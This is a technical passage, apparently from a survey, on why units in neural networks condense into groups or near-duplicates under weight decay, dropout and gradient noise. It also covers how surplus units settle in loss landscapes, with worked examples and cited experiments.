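Aligned networks incur a low regularisation penalty, but that doesn't guarantee that training finds them. Weight decay itself shortens each unit's incoming weight vector without turning it. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the vectors turn anyway. Without weight decay, a wide network can reduce its residuals to zero, and then its units stop moving. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which continually reintroduces a small error, and the units turn in response.

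Their central quantity is the correlation between the residuals and the output of an imaginary unit that points in direction u, a vector of length 1:

q(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ReLU(u·xᵢ)

Where q is negative for a unit's direction, the network's output is on balance too low on the inputs that activate the unit, so more output from a unit with a positive outgoing weight would reduce the error. Units with positive outgoing weights turn towards minima of q, and those with negative outgoing weights turn towards maxima. This is the same rule as in early alignment, with the current residuals in place of the targets. For n training points and a single input variable, q has at most 4n strict extrema, however wide the network is, provided q is not flat over a whole region of active directions.

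Xu, Lin and colleagues divide training into three stages:

1. *Fast fitting.* The error falls quickly to a small value that weight decay sustains, and the units hardly turn. In a very wide network this takes much less time than weight decay needs to have a noticeable effect.
2. *Shrinking amplitudes.* The amplitude of a unit is A = |a|‖w‖. As amplitudes fall, the network corrects its errors more slowly, so the sustained error grows. In the early part of this stage, q grows roughly as e^(2λt) while its extrema stay almost in place.
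3. *Narrowing angles.* The amplitudes settle, the extrema move slowly, and the units near each extremum close in on one another exponentially.

Two equations show why the amplitudes settle and how fast the angles narrow. For a balanced unit with a positive outgoing weight,

dA/dt = −2A(λ + 2q)

dδ/dt = −2R sin δ

where δ is the angle between the unit and a stationary minimum of q, and R is the depth of that minimum. (They use a squared-error loss without the factor 1/2.) The amplitude stops changing when q = −λ/2, because the pull of the data then exactly offsets the decay. Units in directions where q is less negative keep shrinking. Near a minimum of depth λ/2, the second equation becomes dδ/dt = −λ sin δ, so small angles shrink at rate λ. Weaker decay therefore produces slower condensation.

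The amplitude equation also shows why weight decay doesn't remove copies. The relative rate of change, −2(λ + 2q), depends on a unit's direction, not its size. Once two balanced units are parallel, their amplitudes change by the same factor, so a unit three times as large as another stays three times as large. The smaller unit disappears only if the whole group does, and the two never become exact copies.

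Units become balanced during training. Xu, Lin and colleagues show that the difference a² − ‖w‖² shrinks as e^(−2λt), whatever the data. Their theorem about narrowing angles assumes that balance is already exact, that the units start close enough to an extremum, that the set of training inputs activating them doesn't change, and that the extremum is deep enough and moves slowly enough. Under these conditions, the angles between units go to zero even if the extremum keeps moving.

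### The 200-unit experiment

The main experiment used 200 ReLU units and four training points, at x = −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The target function is a flat valley with two sloping sides, and two ReLU units can represent it exactly:

0.2·ReLU(x − 1/3) + 0.2·ReLU(−x − 1/3)

The starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.12, which corresponds to s = 0.4 and puts the network on the linear side of the boundary. Each epoch was one step on all four points, with learning rate 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

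The loss on the data reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the units still pointed in widely scattered directions. The amplitudes levelled off around epoch 16,000. By then the spread of directions had begun to narrow, but tight groups formed only later in the 80,000-epoch run. The error on new inputs also fell long after the training error, a pattern called grokking.

These times fit the equations. With a learning rate of 0.1, a² − ‖w‖² should still be 91% of its starting value at epoch 447, but only 4% by epoch 16,000. Small angles around a stationary minimum should halve about every 7,000 epochs, so a 10° gap at epoch 16,000 would shrink to about a sixtieth of a degree by the end.

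All the active units ended up in two dominant groups and one low-amplitude group. The dead units kept their scattered directions while their amplitudes shrank towards zero. A comparison run with the same starting scale but no weight decay fitted the data quickly, and its units did not condense. A third run, with s = 1 and no weight decay, also formed two dominant groups, but it fitted the data more slowly and left some small active units scattered.

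Events followed the same order for three more target functions, each with three bends. In these cases the units gathered in more directions than the target functions contain, and the penalty biased the final outputs. Xu, Lin and colleagues therefore don't claim that the groups recover the true components of a target. They also describe their theorems as less important than the link they draw between weight decay and direction, which rests on assumptions suggested by the experiments. Their analysis covers only two-layer ReLU networks with one input, so it doesn't show how quickly groups would form in a deep network trained on images or text.

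### A Transformer with and without weight decay

The same researchers twice trained a small two-layer Transformer, with one attention head per layer, on a version of the two-operation task from the previous section. This time the training data left out both (3, 4) and (4, 3), and every pair of operations it included had the correct answer.

The two runs used the same data and starting weights and differed only in weight decay, with coefficients of 0 and 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.8, the norms of the query and key matrices shrank, and their rows formed groups with similar directions in both layers. Accuracy on the missing pairs was also much higher than without weight decay.

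The experiment had one run per setting, and no theory yet connects its results to the three stages. As with the earlier Transformer experiments, similar rows in attention matrices are not evidence of duplicate units, and the comparison can't show that condensation caused the better answers.

### The penalty that dropout adds

Dropout keeps each unit with probability p at each training step and switches it off otherwise. In the usual version, it also divides the output of every unit it keeps by p, so that the average output stays the same. Let cₖ = aₖσ(wₖ·x) be the contribution of unit k on one example. During training the network then outputs Σ ηₖcₖ, where each ηₖ is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each ηₖ has mean 1 and variance 1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p. The ηₖ are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error is

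E(Σₖ ηₖcₖ − y)² = (Σₖ cₖ − y)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σₖ cₖ²

The first term is the error without dropout. The second is an extra penalty on the square of each unit's contribution.

Suppose the target is 4 and p = 1/2, so that the factor (1 − p)/p is 1. If a single unit contributes all 4, the network outputs either 8 or 0. Both are wrong by 4, so the penalty is 4² = 16. If four copies contribute 1 each, the penalty is only 4, because their random errors partly cancel. In general, splitting a contribution equally among m copies divides the penalty by m.

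The earlier contribution vectors show how dropout differs from weight decay. The table assumes p = 1/2 and sums the dropout penalty over two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Contribution vectors | Weight decay, balanced units | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 7 | 25 |
| one unit with (3, 4) | 5 | 25 |
| two copies with (1.5, 2) | 5 | 12.5 |
| four copies with (0.75, 1) | 5 | 6.25 |

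For a fixed total output, the dropout penalty is lowest when all the units make the same contribution on every training example. This is possible only if a single unit can produce the required function. If the task needs several different groups of units, the penalty is lowest when the number of units in each group is proportional to the size of their joint contribution. With six units and two groups contributing 4 and 2, dividing the units four and two gives 16/4 + 4/2 = 6, while dividing them equally gives 6.67. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the arrangement with the lowest penalty.

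The dropout penalty depends on the units' contributions to the output on the training examples, so it doesn't always determine their weights. Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, point out that a network trained with dropout on a single example does not condense, because many incoming vectors give the same activation on one input. With more examples, requiring equal contributions restricts the weights more tightly. They also proved that, in a ReLU network with one input and an added linear term that fits the data exactly, if two units face the same way but bend at different points between the same two neighbouring training inputs, away from the ends of the data, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can lower the penalty while keeping the fit exact. The theorem concerns the penalty's minimum and doesn't prove that training reaches it. For tanh networks, the evidence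 is experimental.

The formula is exact for squared error with dropout only in the last hidden layer. A second, smaller effect depends on the size of the training steps and disappears as they become very small. To test how much of dropout's effect comes from the penalty, Zhang and Xu trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits, either with dropout or with the penalty added to the loss instead. Across dropout rates, the two methods gave similar test accuracy, above 88%, compared with 79% with neither. The training loss and the size of the penalty were also nearly the same.

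Dropout's randomness at each step separates exact copies, but its average effect over many steps, which the penalty describes, pulls units together. Near-copies are therefore the more likely outcome.

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) reports that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units in two-layer networks trained on a new example at every step. This seems to conflict with the evidence that dropout draws units together. One possible explanation is that the dropout penalty strongly discourages units whose large contributions cancel, while still favouring units that do the same job. For example, the two units from the first section, which contribute 50.5 and −49.5 to give a total of 1, add a penalty of about 5,000 at p = 1/2, whereas two units contributing 0.5 each add 0.5.

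### Experiments with dropout

Zhang and Xu (2022, preprint) tested the prediction in a tanh network with 1,000 units and one input. The target function was tanh(x − 6) + tanh(x + 6), which needs only two units. Dropout kept each unit with probability 0.9, and the starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.5, large enough that condensation doesn't normally occur.

The network fitted the training points well with and without dropout, starting from the same weights. Without dropout, the weights stayed close to their initial values and the output oscillated between the points. With dropout, the units whose weights were not close to zero gathered in a few directions, and the output was much smoother. The same thing happened in a network with two hidden layers.

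Two further tests help identify the cause. In one, Zhang and Xu trained the network without dropout for 200,000 steps, until the loss was small, and then switched on either dropout or the explicit penalty. Both moved the network from the solution it had found towards a condensed one. The explicit penalty contains no randomness, so condensation does not require the randomness of dropout. In the other test, they trained without dropout on batches of two examples, which makes the gradient noisy. They saw no significant condensation, though testing a single batch size on a single small problem cannot rule out an effect of gradient noise elsewhere.

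The effect also appeared with more inputs. In a teacher-student experiment, a network of 100 tanh units learned from 30 examples produced by a single tanh unit with ten inputs. All the units ended up in two orientations when trained using dropout with a keep probability of 0.5, but they did not condense without dropout.

Zhang and Xu used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found the smallest number of directions such that every unit's incoming vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with at least one of them, then divided that number by the layer's width. In the two layers they reported, this ratio tended to be lower with dropout. The ratio measures only similarity of direction, and the threshold allows angles of up to 18° between a unit's vector and its group's direction.

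Xu and colleagues explain these results intuitively in their overview of condensation. When dropout switches off some units, the remaining ones must compensate, which they can do best if they compute similar functions. The variance formula shows this more precisely, since adding similar units averages out the random errors.

Dropout also avoids the slow start that very small weights cause. On the tanh problem, Zhang and Xu's network with dropout and ordinary starting weights reached a loss of 0.00001 after about 100,000 epochs. A network with small starting weights and no dropout took 900,000 epochs to escape from a plateau near a saddle point. This comparison covers only one small problem, and a network can reach a low loss before its units finish condensing. In the 200-unit experiment with weight decay, the network fitted its data within 447 epochs, but its units needed tens of thousands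 more to form tight groups.

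## How gradient noise can make two units identical

Stochastic gradient descent is noisy even without dropout, because each random batch gives a slightly different estimate of the gradient. When two units are nearly identical, every batch pushes them in nearly the same way, so the noise hardly changes the difference between them. Under some conditions it even shrinks that difference. Chen and colleagues call this pull towards simpler networks stochastic collapse. They proved that it can reduce a unit's weights to zero. Their evidence that it can make two units identical comes from a toy model and from experiments on image classifiers that also used weight decay.

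### Two kinds of invariant set

Chen and colleagues study two kinds of invariant set (a region of weight space that training cannot leave). Both occur in almost every network.

Each hidden unit has one set of the first kind, which contains the settings where the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If σ(0) = 0, as with ReLU, tanh and GELU, gradient updates cannot move the unit out of this set. The gradient for its outgoing weights is multiplied by σ(0), and the gradient for its incoming weights is multiplied by the outgoing weights, so both are zero.

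Each pair of units in a layer has one set of the second kind, which contains the settings in which the two units are exact copies. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units therefore has 100 sets for vanished units and 4,950 for identical pairs.

A mirror symmetry explains both kinds. The weights of two units can be written as u + sd and u − sd, where u is their average, d is a fixed direction and s measures how far apart they are. Swapping the units turns s into −s and leaves the loss on every example unchanged. A smooth function with the same value at s and −s has zero slope at s = 0, so no example's gradient can separate two identical units. For a vanished tanh unit, the mirror operation flips the signs of all its weights, which leaves its contribution unchanged. GELU has this symmetry only approximately near zero, but Chen and colleagues proved that an approximate symmetry is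 enough.

### Why fading noise shrinks a small difference

Close to the mirror, a training step multiplies s by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the current batch's loss along s. Suppose that half the batches have h = −1.2 and the other half h = 1. The average curvature is −0.1, so the full loss has a local maximum at s = 0, and gradient descent without noise would move the units apart. With random batches, the outcome depends on the learning rate:

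| Learning rate | Factor when h = −1.2 | Factor when h = 1 | Size of the product | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.9 | 1.008 | the units separate |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | the units merge |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | −0.5 | 1.4 | the units separate |

The noise tends to merge the units because its effects multiply. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original amount. Additive noise of constant strength would not merge them, since it would keep moving them apart even at s = 0. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes a similar contrast for networks without a nonlinear activation function: the noise of random batches never raises the rank of their weight matrices, while constant noise sometimes does.

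Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, shows that in general the difference between the two units shrinks to zero if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, including the contribution of weight decay. When the average curvature is negative, this requires a learning rate above roughly −2·mean(h)/mean(h²). In the example, that estimate is 0.164, close to the exact threshold of 0.167. The units stop converging there if the learning rate exceeds about 1.38, because each step then overshoots too far.

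Chen and colleagues use a continuous version called geometric Brownian motion:

dz = μz dt + ζz dB

Here z is the distance from the invariant set, μ is the drift away from it, ζ is the noise strength, and B is a continuous random walk. The drift and noise terms both shrink in proportion to z. The logarithm of z drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so z collapses to zero if μ < ζ²/2.

With μ = 0.02 and ζ = 0.3, the rate is 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025, and after 400 units of time the median path has shrunk to about 0.00005 of its starting value. With ζ = 0.1 instead, the rate is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, and the median path has grown about 400-fold. The mean grows about 3,000-fold in both cases. When ζ = 0.3, a few extreme paths account for that growth while nearly all the others collapse.

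For a general loss L with one direction leading away from the set, the result depends on

α = L″(0) + ½D″(0)

where D(z) is the diffusion, half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. The set attracts training if α is positive and doesn't if α is negative, provided that D″(0) is positive. In geometric Brownian motion L″(0) = −μ and D″(0) = ζ², which gives the earlier condition. Because D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch should strengthen the attraction.

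L″(0) can be negative while α is positive, so training can settle at a saddle point or even a local maximum. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(z² − μ)², which has two minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. They simulated it with μ = 1.5, for which the threshold is ζ = √3, or about 1.73. The runs gathered around the minima with ζ = 0.1 and collapsed onto the maximum with ζ = 2.5.

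### Noise in many directions

Two units in a real layer can differ in hundreds or thousands of weights, and noise in many directions need not pull them together. If the noise is equally strong in k directions, the logarithm of the distance between them drifts at the rate μ + (k − 2)ζ²/2. The noise therefore pulls the units together for k = 1, has no net effect for k = 2 and pushes them apart for larger k. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, also conclude that when noise of this kind acts in more than one direction, the loss or weight decay must supply the pull.

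Real gradient noise isn't equally strong in all directions, so this calculation doesn't rule out attraction. Chen and colleagues showed that, in many dimensions, the set is attractive if the loss and the noise satisfy an inequality in every direction leading away from it. They did not show that pairs of units in a deep network meet this condition.

Their theorem about a vanishing unit covers a much smaller model, with one unit, one input and random noise added to the targets at every step (label noise). The unit collapses to zero if

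½σ′(0)ηζ² > |Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ| / Σᵢ xᵢ²

The right-hand side measures how strongly the data favour keeping the unit. With tanh activation, targets equal to the inputs and a learning rate of 0.1, the unit survives unless the noise amplitude ζ exceeds about 4.5. A unit that captures a clear pattern therefore withstands moderate noise.

To study identical units, Chen and colleagues simulated a network with two nonlinear units, again with label noise. The weights of the two units became equal during training. A higher learning rate or stronger noise sped this up, but past a certain point the attraction weakened or stopped. The discrete calculation in the table has a similar upper limit, while the formula for α does not. The simulation shows that this can happen, but Chen and colleagues give no general proof that noise attracts training to the sets of weights where two units are identical.

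### What label noise does and doesn't equalise

A pair of linear units, with σ(z) = z and an input fixed at 1, shows why a general proof would need further conditions. If r is the current residual including label noise, one step changes a to a − ηrw and w to w − ηra. In both units, this multiplies a + w by 1 − ηr and a − w by 1 + ηr. If a + w starts at 2 in one unit and 6 in the other, the ratio therefore stays at 1 to 3 throughout training.

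For a positive target, label noise gradually shrinks a − w to zero in each unit, making its incoming and outgoing weights equal. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that noise also makes all the units in such a network contribute with the same sign. But the balanced units are still not identical, because the second unit in the example ends up contributing nine times as much as the first.

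With several inputs, label noise can align the units' directions. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, studied a two-layer linear network using a determinant computed from all its weights. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise keeps this determinant constant, whereas label noise drives it exponentially towards zero from any starting weights. A zero determinant means the weights have lost at least one independent direction, but the units need not all be parallel. A simplified model containing only noise suggests pairs of units tend to align, but the full equations remain unsolved.

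*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) analyses training after every unit lies along the target's direction. The network then converges close to the target, and all but the smallest units stay almost exactly aligned. These units can still differ in length, so they need not be identical.

Label noise can equalise units if the activation function has a suitable shape. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, proved this for two-layer networks with fixed outgoing weights and activation functions such as z³ + z. After the network has fitted its examples, label noise moves it slowly through the zero-loss solutions towards those where the loss surface is flattest. For inputs of length 1, flatness depends on the units' squared slopes, σ′(z)², summed over the training examples.

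A calculation with σ(z) = z³ shows why the flattest solution has equal units. Suppose that two units must together contribute 2 on one example:

| Contributions | Sum of squared slopes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 18.0 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 2 and 0 | 22.7 |

According to the theorem, every unit ends up with practically the same weighted sum on each training example if the learning rate is small enough. The units need not be exact copies, because their incoming weights can still differ in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. The proof requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. With more examples than dimensions, Gatmiry and colleagues observed several clusters of units instead of one.

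The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, whose slope is 1 wherever a unit is active. Two active ReLU units with fixed outgoing weights have the same sum of squared slopes no matter how they split their joint contribution, so becoming equal doesn't increase flatness.

These results also depend on noise that continues after the network has fitted its data. Varre and colleagues point out that in regression with more parameters than the data require, the noise from random batches is proportional to the loss, so it disappears when the network fits every example exactly. That may be why, in the dropout experiments of the previous section, training a tanh network on batches of two examples produced no significant condensation.

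### Measurements in VGG-16 and ResNet-18

To look for identical units in larger networks, Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, the 16-layer VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most units in these networks are filters, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. All runs used a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005 and GELU instead of ReLU, and VGG-16 had no dropout.

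They measured the normalised distance between the weights of every pair of units in a layer. After 100,000 training steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large clusters of similar units. When they ordered the units by their incoming weights, the same clusters appeared in the distances between outgoing weights. Units in a cluster were therefore similar in both their incoming and outgoing weights, which made them close to full copies of each other.

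As training went on, nearly all the distances in some layers settled around 2, the value for perpendicular vectors. In other layers, a growing number of pairs had distances near zero.

The 10% criterion for identical units may be looser than it sounds. The researchers describe applying a cut-off of 0.1 to the normalised distance, which is a squared measure, so two vectors of equal length at that cut-off differ by about 32% of their length, or 18° in direction. They are still far closer than vectors with hundreds of entries would be by chance. The researchers also excluded vanished units, whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer.

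Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the independent fraction fell sharply where the number of filters doubles from 256 to 512, as if many of the additional filters were surplus. In ResNet-18, the fraction went up and down from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Two units in the later layer are guaranteed to stay identical only if the corresponding units in the earlier layer are identical too.

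Changing the batch size had no such clear effect. In theory, halving the batch size should strengthen the noise as much as doubling the learning rate does, but the number of independent units changed in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither: their theory assumes that batches are drawn with replacement, and random changes to the training images also add noise.

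In another experiment, the researchers trained both networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. Averaged over eight runs, networks that spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent units when the rate was lowered and reached higher test accuracy afterwards.

Their explanation comes from a linear teacher-student experiment. Noise stops the student from learning any pattern in the data whose strength is below ηζ²/2. Lowering the learning rate η tenfold lowers this threshold tenfold, but the patterns that noise has pushed closest to zero take longest to recover. The student therefore learns the strong patterns and mostly leaves out the weak ones, many of which are accidents of the training data. The experiment models patterns vanishing rather than units becoming identical,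 so it doesn't show that identical units caused the image classifiers' higher accuracy.

### Separating noise from weight decay

Weight decay makes the learning-rate results harder to interpret. With this form of training, raising the learning rate tenfold also raises the total weight decay about tenfold over the same number of steps. A network that spends longer at the high rate also undergoes more decay before the rate falls. Stronger noise, more weight decay or both could therefore explain the smaller number of independent units.

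The label-noise experiments are better evidence that noise is the cause, because the learning rate and the decay coefficient stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues gave a chosen percentage of the images a random wrong label, drawn afresh for each batch. After a million steps, networks with more label noise had fewer independent units. But random wrong labels also weaken the average signal the network learns from, so this test doesn't isolate noise either.

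Ziyin's experiment suggests that weight decay helps make units alike. He trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay and measured the correlations between units in the layer before the output. With weight decay, the units formed blocks that responded alike. Without it, these blocks were rare, even though the random batches still supplied noise. Correlated activations show that units are near-duplicates, but their weights may still differ. The experiment also covers only one layer of one architecture.

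He also proved that, for any two different units, replacing both units' weights with their average lowers the penalised loss if weight decay is strong enough. Averaging always reduces the sum of their squared weights, and with a large enough coefficient this reduction outweighs any increase in the error. Sometimes very little decay is enough. The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²) has its minimum at equal weights for every positive γ, and at γ = 0.1 both are about 0.476.

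The weight decay penalty on balanced parallel ReLU units is the same however a given combined output is split between them, so averaging the units lowers the penalty only by reducing that output. GELU lacks the scaling property behind this exception, so weight decay may have helped to equalise the units in Chen and colleagues' networks.

### From pairs to groups

Ramachandran and Sra ask how merging pairs build up into larger groups. Their model uses ideas from percolation theory, which studies how clusters join as links form between them. If each pair of groups merges at a constant rate of 1/N, where N is the number of units, then the number of remaining groups, M, changes at a rate dM/dt of about −M²/(2N), and the average group size N/M grows as 1 + t/2. This average reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 at times 2, 6, 14 and 30, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

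The structure of the network affects how the groups combine. Ramachandran and Sra compared an ordinary flat layer with units arranged in a binary tree, and trained both with weight decay. With 32 units, all the units in the tree merged into one group in 47% of runs, sometimes when two groups of 16 joined at once. In the flat layer, units joined groups one at a time, and two groups remained. Weight decay also made the intervals between successive levels of merging even, instead of doubling each time.

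They extended the theory to Adam under additional assumptions and checked its central condition, the one for trapping, in a Transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. The condition held for pairs of feed-forward units at 50–62% of the checkpoints, but bursts of instability repeatedly interrupted the merging. Across the whole network, they measured the effective rank of the weight matrices instead of counting merged units. A falling rank is compatible with merging but doesn't prove it.

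Merging in this model is also reversible. In a simulation with six units, groups that had formed under label noise broke up after the task changed at step 3,000. Near-copies can separate if a new task pushes them apart strongly enough to overcome the noise. Exact copies cannot separate, which could hinder later learning.

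## Where surplus units end up when the task needs fewer

If a layer has forty units and the task needs only four, the surplus units remain in the network, and the shape of the loss limits where they can settle. Every point at which a narrow network stops learning also exists in each wider network, with several identical copies replacing one or more of the original units. Some of these points trap training and others only delay it. Those with zero loss are solutions that contain repeated units.

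### Splitting one unit into two

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a saddle if some small move away from it lowers the loss, and a minimum if none does. Suppose a narrow network is at a critical point, and one of its units has incoming weights w and outgoing weight 3. Replace that unit with two units that both have incoming weights w, and give them outgoing weights 3λ and 3(1 − λ). These add up to 3 for every λ, so the wider network computes the same function and has the same residuals. The gradients for the new pair are

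∂L/∂a₁ = ∂L/∂a₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ σ(w·xᵢ)

∂L/∂w₁ = λ · (1/n) Σᵢ 3rᵢ σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

∂L/∂w₂ = (1 − λ) · (1/n) Σᵢ 3rᵢ σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

The sums on the right are the gradients of the original unit, which are zero, so the wider network is also at a critical point for any λ. For example, an outgoing weight of 3 could be split into 1 and 2 (λ = 1/3) or 6 and −3 (λ = 2). The narrow network's critical point therefore becomes a line of critical points in the wider network, all with the same loss.

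The loss landscape of a network contains all the critical points of every narrower network of the same depth. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved this in 2000 for networks with one hidden layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved it for fully connected networks of any depth in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), and called it the embedding principle. Each added unit normally adds one more direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss. A longer paper from the same group, *Embedding Principle* (2021), shows that one way of splitting units works for every data set, loss function and activation function.

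### When the split point is a minimum

Suppose the narrow network is at a minimum. Whether the wider network can stay at the split point depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Let their incoming weights become w + (1 − λ)d and w − λd, where d is any small vector. The average of the two, weighted by λ and 1 − λ, is still w, so the first-order effects cancel. For a network with one output, the loss changes by about

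½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀBd, with B = (3/n) Σᵢ rᵢ σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

Here σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. If the unit has only one incoming weight, B is a single number, and its sign decides the matter:

| λ | Outgoing weights | λ(1 − λ) | If B is positive | If B is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | minimum | saddle |
| 1/3 | 1 and 2 | 0.22 | minimum | saddle |
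| 2 | 6 and −3 | −2 | saddle | minimum |

With more incoming weights, B is a matrix, and dᵀBd can be positive for some directions d and negative for others. When both signs occur, every split with two nonzero outgoing weights is a saddle. A stretch of minima exists only if dᵀBd has the same sign in every direction, which is hard to satisfy for a unit with many inputs.

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training ends at such a minimum. They trained networks of one to five units, with two inputs, one output and no biases, until the weights stopped changing. In 10% to 30% of runs, at least two units ended with the same incoming weights. Adding biases removed almost all of these minima, and earlier theoretical work predicted much the same for networks with several outputs or hidden layers. Copies that keep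 a network at a poor loss therefore seem to be mainly a problem in very small networks, at least without gradient noise. Such noise can hold two units together even at a saddle.

If the narrow network is at a saddle with a clear downhill direction, so is every wider network made from it by splitting, as Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. If the narrow network fits its data perfectly, all the residuals are zero and so is B, and every value of λ gives another perfect solution.

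### Plateaus on the way to a solution

Training can slow down for a long time near a saddle even if it eventually escapes. Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network with 500 units on 50 points, starting from small weights. The loss almost stopped falling when the network's output nearly matched that of the best one-unit network. The network later reached a solution whose output matched that of the best three-unit network.

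A ReLU network with 400 units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, reached a similar plateau. There the researchers discarded units with very small weights and grouped the rest, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 within each group. They merged each of the resulting 58 groups into one unit and resumed training. The 58-unit network soon stalled at the same loss, and the two networks agreed on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. The experiment shows how much duplication there can be partway through training from small weights, but not how much would remain at the end.

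Plateaus in the error are easier to interpret in teacher-student experiments, because the teacher's units are known. David Saad and Sara Solla described one such plateau in *On-line learning in soft committee machines* (1995). During this plateau, each student unit resembles all the teacher's units about equally, so none has specialised in a particular teacher unit. The student units must diverge from one another before the error can fall much further.

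*Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for a related solution. The teacher has k units with perpendicular incoming vectors of length 1 and outgoing weights of 1. The inputs are normally distributed, and the activation function is erf, an S-shaped curve like tanh. The best student with only one unit has an outgoing weight of k and an incoming vector of length 1/√(2k − 1) that points along the average of the teacher's incoming vectors. For a teacher with four units, the outgoing weight is 4 and the length is 0.38. By the splitting argument, every wider student also has critical points at which all its incoming vectors point along this average and its outgoing weights add up to 4.

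### What happens when units are scarce

A student with several units, but fewer than the teacher, has to divide the work. Each student unit could copy one teacher unit or stand in for a group of them. When one unit stands in for k others, the mean squared error is

(2/π) [k·π/6 − k² arcsin(1/(2k))]

A student unit that averages k teacher units has an error of 0 for k = 1, 0.023 for k = 2 and 0.041 for k = 3. If two student units have to imitate four teacher units and each averages two, the total error is 0.046. If one copies a single teacher unit and the other averages the remaining three, the total falls to 0.041. Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for erf units in general, the best division into copies and averages has one averaging unit, and every other unit copies a different teacher unit.

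In the simulations, training reached the arrangement with an averaging unit from all 20 random starts when the student had fewer than about 46% as many units as the teacher. Above about 60%, each student unit approximately copied a different teacher unit, and none averaged the rest. Between these limits, either could happen. From roughly 60% to 75%, training led to the approximate copies even though they had a higher error than the arrangement with an averaging unit.

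No two student units did the same job in any of these solutions. The results apply to a very regular teacher, although small ReLU students behaved similarly. The results suggest that duplication comes from having spare units, since student units with the same random starts and training rule do different jobs when there are too few of them.

### Where the spare units settle

With more student units than teacher units, the student can fit the teacher perfectly in many ways. The 2021 paper by Şimşek and colleagues describes all of them for a certain class of smooth activation functions, assuming unlimited data that cover the whole input space. Every student unit must belong to one of two kinds of group:

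- The units in a working group have the same incoming weights as one teacher unit, and their outgoing weights add up to that unit's outgoing weight.
- The units in a zero group share any incoming weights at all, and their outgoing weights add up to zero. A single unit with an outgoing weight of zero also counts.

To test this, they trained 50 students with ten units each on a teacher with four. All 50 fitted the teacher, and all 500 student units could be classified in this way. Of these, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero and 54 belonged to pairs that cancelled. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) gives a single example in more detail, with a teacher whose two units had outgoing weights of 10 and 8. In a student with ten units, eight formed two groups whose outgoing weights added up to 10 and 8, and the remaining two cancelled.

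The theorem requires units in the same group to have equal incoming weights but lets their outgoing weights differ, so these units can be merged without being exact copies. It doesn't cover ReLU, whose scaling symmetry allows units to have incoming weight vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length. With a finite data set, units can also agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere.

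Spare units also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. If a task needs exactly four units and the network has four, there are 4! = 24 perfect solutions, which differ only in the order of the units, and no path of zero loss connects them. A fifth unit creates such paths. While its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the loss until they match those of a working unit. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from the old unit to the new one. During this shift the two units are copies of each other, and the loss stays at zero. Once the old unit's outgoing weight reaches zero, its incoming weights can change in the same way.

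### When sharing a job reduces noise

Several student units can share one teacher unit only if their outgoing weights can adjust. If every outgoing weight is fixed at 1, two students that copy the same teacher unit will together contribute twice as much as they should, so one of them has to output zero instead.

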